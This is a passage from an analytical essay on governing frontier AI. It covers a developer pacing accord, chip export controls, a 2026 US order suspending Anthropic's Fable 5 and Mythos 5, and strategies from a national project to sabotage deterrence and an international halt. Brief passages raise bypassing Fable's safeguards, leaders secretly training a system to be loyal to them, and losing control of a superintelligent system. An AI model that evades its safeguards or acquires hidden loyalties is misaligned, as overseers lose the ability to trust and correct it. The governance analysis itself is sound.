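The accord's membership is a bigger problem. Of the eight developers within about eight months of the best model in Epoch AI's August scores, five signed: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The sixth signatory, Nvidia, is mainly a chip company. The other three developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, did not sign, though Moonshot and Alibaba scored closer to the leaders than Google, Meta or xAI did. Z.ai did not sign either. All four of these companies have published open-weight models, so their decisions affect everyone who might download one.

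Amodei appears to accept that American companies could not delay for long. Freedom Bunker quotes him as writing in his second essay that the leading American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their pace, even perfect cooperation among American companies would delay a dangerous system by no more than six to 12 months, and he wants a year or two. A six-week delay uses about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

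He has proposed ways to lengthen it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on chip exports to China, better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. These measures and slower progress at the American frontier would both hold Chinese developers back if they depend heavily on copying American models. But if they can make similar progress by themselves, a pact that leaves them out may mainly change who is ahead.

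Even an agreement that included them could not recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have. A pact among the leaders is therefore what Yudkowsky called a majoritarian strategy, which relies on the leaders' systems and other defences to contain whatever actors outside the pact do.

Some critics would not trust the leading developers to set even their own pace. The writer Dave Karpf (2026, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower one, and argues that society should stop entrusting him with so much power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, says Amodei's proposed law would let incumbents with large legal teams write the rules meant for them and keep new competitors out. If a few companies agree on limits that suit them, the public may find it hard to tell whether those limits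 are meant to improve safety or to protect the companies' interests.

Amodei also wants the rules to come from outside the industry. He wrote in November that only a law could ensure widespread compliance, and that there was a "sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American legislation has largely stalled but that Democrats, many of whom want a bill, take control of Congress in January. An American law could bind Google without its consent and keep Anthropic from falling behind if it waited. It would not directly govern Moonshot's or Alibaba's training in China.

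## Few actors that states could control

A government can constrain a developer without its consent by controlling something the developer needs. It can restrict chip sales, inspect data centres, give orders to companies in its jurisdiction and decide who may use a particular model. Each of these powers leaves a different set of actors out of reach.

| A government acts on | It can | It misses |
|---|---|---|
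| Chips | License sales and track resales | Owners of chips already sold, smugglers, and anyone who needs only a few |
| Data centres | Inspect them and limit what they run | Hidden sites, small clusters and sites abroad |
| Companies | Order, audit or nationalise them | Foreign companies and people working alone |
| Access to a closed model | Bar some users or shut the service | Users of rival models, open-weight copies or stolen weights |

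Controls on chips and data centres mostly limit T, the set of actors able to train a dangerous system. An order about access mostly affects customers. Customers are not in R, the set of actors able to run or release such a system without permission.

### Controlling chips

Chips are easier to control than weights or methods because they are physical objects that come from a few factories. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating the most advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said. A chip can also work out its own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places, and its built-in software could disable it in the wrong country. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect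 such features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

Actual American controls have been much looser. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The chip company Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip slowed down enough to sell there legally, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The government banned H800 sales to China in October 2023, but Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, and smugglers brought in others. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Peter Barnett puts a frontier training run at 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so 140,000 would be enough for at least one run if a single developer had them all.

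A government can also relax its own controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved customers in China the H200, a much better chip than the ones it had been selling there.

The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, because smuggled and rented chips are harder to gather into one big cluster. But they have not kept these developers far from the frontier, since Moonshot and Alibaba were within six months of the best score in August 2026. The controls also do very little to stop someone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 from running it, which takes one server.

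### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the United States used export controls on an AI model instead of a chip. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received an order on 12 June to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The statement attributes the order only to "the US government", but the law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. The firm knew of no earlier case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model.

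Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more safeguards and was open to the general public. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both for all its customers because the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and foreign staff. Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, but Anthropic withdrew it at once when ordered to.

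The administration feared that hostile actors could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor, and the company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order removed one product from the market while others with the same capability remained available.

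The restrictions did not last long. Fortune (2026) reports that, in a letter of 26 June, the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the bans on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

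This is good evidence that a government can quickly control a closed model whose developer is under its law, though the order worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights. The order was meant to cut off foreigners, but it cut off Americans too. By Anthropic's account, it did not forbid the company's American staff to use the models or train their successors.

### What four strategies need

Strategists have proposed very different uses for such powers. A government could run a single project of its own, threaten to sabotage its rivals' projects, join other states in a worldwide halt, or regulate private firms lightly. These strategies rely on different versions of the four claims:

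| Strategy | Frontier claim | Training claim | Deployment claim | Control claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government-led project | One country must be far ahead | Must hold until the project can stop others | Must hold until then | Needed over firms at home |
| Threatened sabotage, with nonproliferation | Few large projects, but no long lead | Must hold against terrorists and small hostile states | Must hold against the same actors | Rivals need not agree, but must be able to see and damage one another's large projects |
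| International halt | Not needed | Helps, because every able actor must be within reach | Must hold for any system already dangerous | Needed worldwide |
| Light regulation | Helps officials know whom to supervise | Needed if defences fail | Needed if defences fail | Needed over firms at home |

### A single government project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of developing superintelligence before the end of the decade. The leading laboratories would join forces under government security, stay ahead of China, and use some of their lead to make the system safe. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher say they think this strategy is extremely dangerous. As they describe its intended outcome, the United States would turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage, stop competing projects and perhaps force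 other nations into a US-led regime.

The plan needs all four claims, but only until the project wins. Until then, the inequality for first movers applies to the country as a whole. If China is seven months behind and safety work takes six, the project has one month to decide what to do and do it. Controlling American firms is likely to be the easiest part, because a government that can suspend a commercial model can probably bring domestic laboratories into one project.

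Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reasons for such a race also make it self-defeating. A government would race because it believed that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that its rivals knew this. But a rival that believed this would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. An AI that could defeat a great power would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and hurrying would make that more likely. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

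Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust problem, like the players in Grace's game with a 50% risk. Their objection is strong against anyone who expects AI to give a decisive advantage and admits that nobody knows how to control such a system. It is weaker against a government that thinks control will be easy, or that its rival could not find and damage the project in time. It also applies little to companies that race for profit.

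### One Western project or several

A government might merge its companies' projects to make them safer, even without a race to dominate China. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end racing between Western companies, though teams within the project might still compete. The benefit would be smaller if regulation could have restrained the companies anyway, or if competition would have led them to publish safety research and scrutinise one another's systems. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could give the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, working faster, or blockading Taiwan, the source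 of much of the chip supply, to slow the American project. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop and use its lead for safety.

A single project would have fewer security systems to protect and probably better government help. It would also be a more valuable target, so rivals might attack it earlier and with more resources. Forethought thinks a single project would probably do more to protect model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources and the strongest motive to steal them.

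Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. With several projects, each has an incentive to sell its best systems, and outsiders with the necessary expertise can expose wrongdoing. A single project could keep its most capable system to itself. Its leaders might also secretly train the system to be loyal to them, and fewer independent experts would be able to discover this. A government could require the project to let many companies sell access to its models, but the project might abandon this policy once it had enough power. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, though it calls the overall effect very unclear.

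The main reply uses Dewey's point that every additional project adds another chance of catastrophe. Suppose each of five projects has an independent 2% chance of causing one. Merging them into a single project with a 2% chance then removes about eight percentage points of risk. If dictatorship is as bad as the catastrophe, the merger is worthwhile if it raises the chance of dictatorship by less than eight points. But if the merger provokes China and the extra haste raises the single project's risk to 6%, the merger removes only about four points.

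Barnett and Scher doubt that having several projects would protect against a seizure of power, because one project could still pull ahead or use extortion. Forethought's argument is therefore strongest when the projects are close in capability, but that is also when racing is most dangerous.

### Threatening to sabotage rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would wait while the United States built a superintelligence. Satellites could easily find a giant project in the American desert, and many of the researchers it would need are Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the great powers deter each other by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the others with AI would have to expect them to disable its project before it succeeded.

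A rival might escalate in steps, first spying on the project, then quietly corrupting its training data or making its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with malicious software, and as a last resort bomb the building. Burying a data centre would not be a reliable defence, because construction could take three to five times as long and insiders could still damage it.

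For the threat to work, a state has to act before its rival gains a decisive advantage:

time to discover the project + time to disable it < time the project needs to succeed.

Suppose a rival takes four months to find a project and two more to prepare an attack. It would be ready six months before the end of a project that needs a year in a huge data centre, but far too late if the project needs only three weeks of further training on a model it already has. Barnett and Scher note that a small amount of further training would be very hard to detect.

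Deterrence can therefore work even with many capable developers, provided that building superintelligence takes a large project that rivals can see and damage. Rivals would not have to let inspectors in, although inspections would help them avoid attacking harmless data centres. This strategy might still work in the invented world where talks between two hostile states had failed.

A standoff based on sabotage, however, would require each project to be secure enough to keep terrorists out but insecure enough for a rival state to get in. Each side will also repair the weaknesses that the other has used, so sabotage may become harder over time. Barnett and Scher add that leaders may not be willing to bomb a data centre in peacetime. Even if the standoff held, a state might still build an uncontrollable system for economic reasons, without seeking to dominate anyone.

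The threat of sabotage is unlikely to deter terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues combine it with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from such actors. They want chips to be tracked, and they want developers to protect model weights from terrorists and from insiders who might publish them. They think protecting weights from a rival superpower is implausible, since it could take years and drive away foreign researchers. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Their plan can therefore still work if several great powers can run a dangerous system, but not if everyone can download one.

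### Halting everyone who can train

A halt requires much more of states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a halt that could last for decades. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A halt lasting decades would therefore have to cover every country.

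The United States and China would lead the coalition and try to bring in nearly all other states with security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, because tracking only new chips would leave each country suspecting the other of hiding old ones.

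A short calculation shows why the proposal also restricts research. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If a run used half of that, 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year. If the trend continued, an unmonitored cluster could match the largest prohibited run much sooner:

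| Years of further research | Operations for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks |

The coalition would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This is a few-actors claim about researchers, and it becomes less plausible as AI systems learn to do the research themselves, since a government would then have to monitor those systems as well as people.

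A halt also has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if such a system already existed, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures.

Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want the capabilities a halt would forbid, such as hacking, and that states will break a treaty they cannot verify. Their objection is mainly to voluntary halts, and the MIRI proposal answers part of it with inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption of the offending project. That disruption is close to the sabotage used under MAIM. The main difference is that rivals under MAIM can ignore a small developer with no chance of reaching superintelligence, while a halt has to find and stop that developer if it could train a forbidden system.

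The United States and China have so far agreed to much less. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The two governments planned another exchange by November. Such a channel might keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters if both are considering sabotage. But neither the channel nor the dialogue limits anyone's training, and a halt would require both governments to admit inspectors.

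### Light regulation and the case against nonproliferation

The strategy closest to current practice leaves companies in charge, while the government tests their models, helps protect the model weights and discourages reckless competition. The government needs to control only domestic firms, and the strategy provokes China less and brings economic benefits sooner than a national project would. But Barnett and Scher say they have seen no credible account of how this strategy could remain stable, because open release would eventually give very capable models to malicious actors. Light regulation would then have to rely on defences strong enough that the number of such actors would not matter.

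Some researchers think defence is the better choice anyway. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that a government would have to monitor more and more people and computers to keep a dangerous capability scarce as its cost falls. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and would use that time to prepare society for the capability's spread.

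The 16-chip calculation supports her point about monitoring. After a few years of progress, a limit that seems generous today would have to cover ordinary companies and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues accept this but draw the opposite conclusion, that governments must stop the research before it happens.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments could enforce nonproliferation, and they think that trying would make society more fragile. If only a few companies may offer powerful models, everyone depends on the same few systems, and one failure affects everyone. They would put most defences at the points attackers target, for example in email filters that catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

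The Fable 5 suspension illustrates their worry. One disputed report about the model led to an order that cut off all its users, including people who used it to repair software. The Commerce Department then had to readmit cyber defenders before anyone else. The defenders would have lost less if there had been more suppliers of equally capable models.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach suits harms that society can absorb and learn from, such as fraud and many cyberattacks. It is less convincing for an engineered pandemic, where the first successful attack might kill millions before anyone could adapt. Scher and colleagues argue that at least one future technology, possibly biological weapons, will probably be too hard to defend against. Even for such threats, temporary nonproliferation may be compatible with Toner's approach. A ban on publishing AI models with expert virology skills would not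 keep them scarce forever, but it could lengthen the adaptation buffer, giving governments more time to improve vaccines and the screening of DNA orders.
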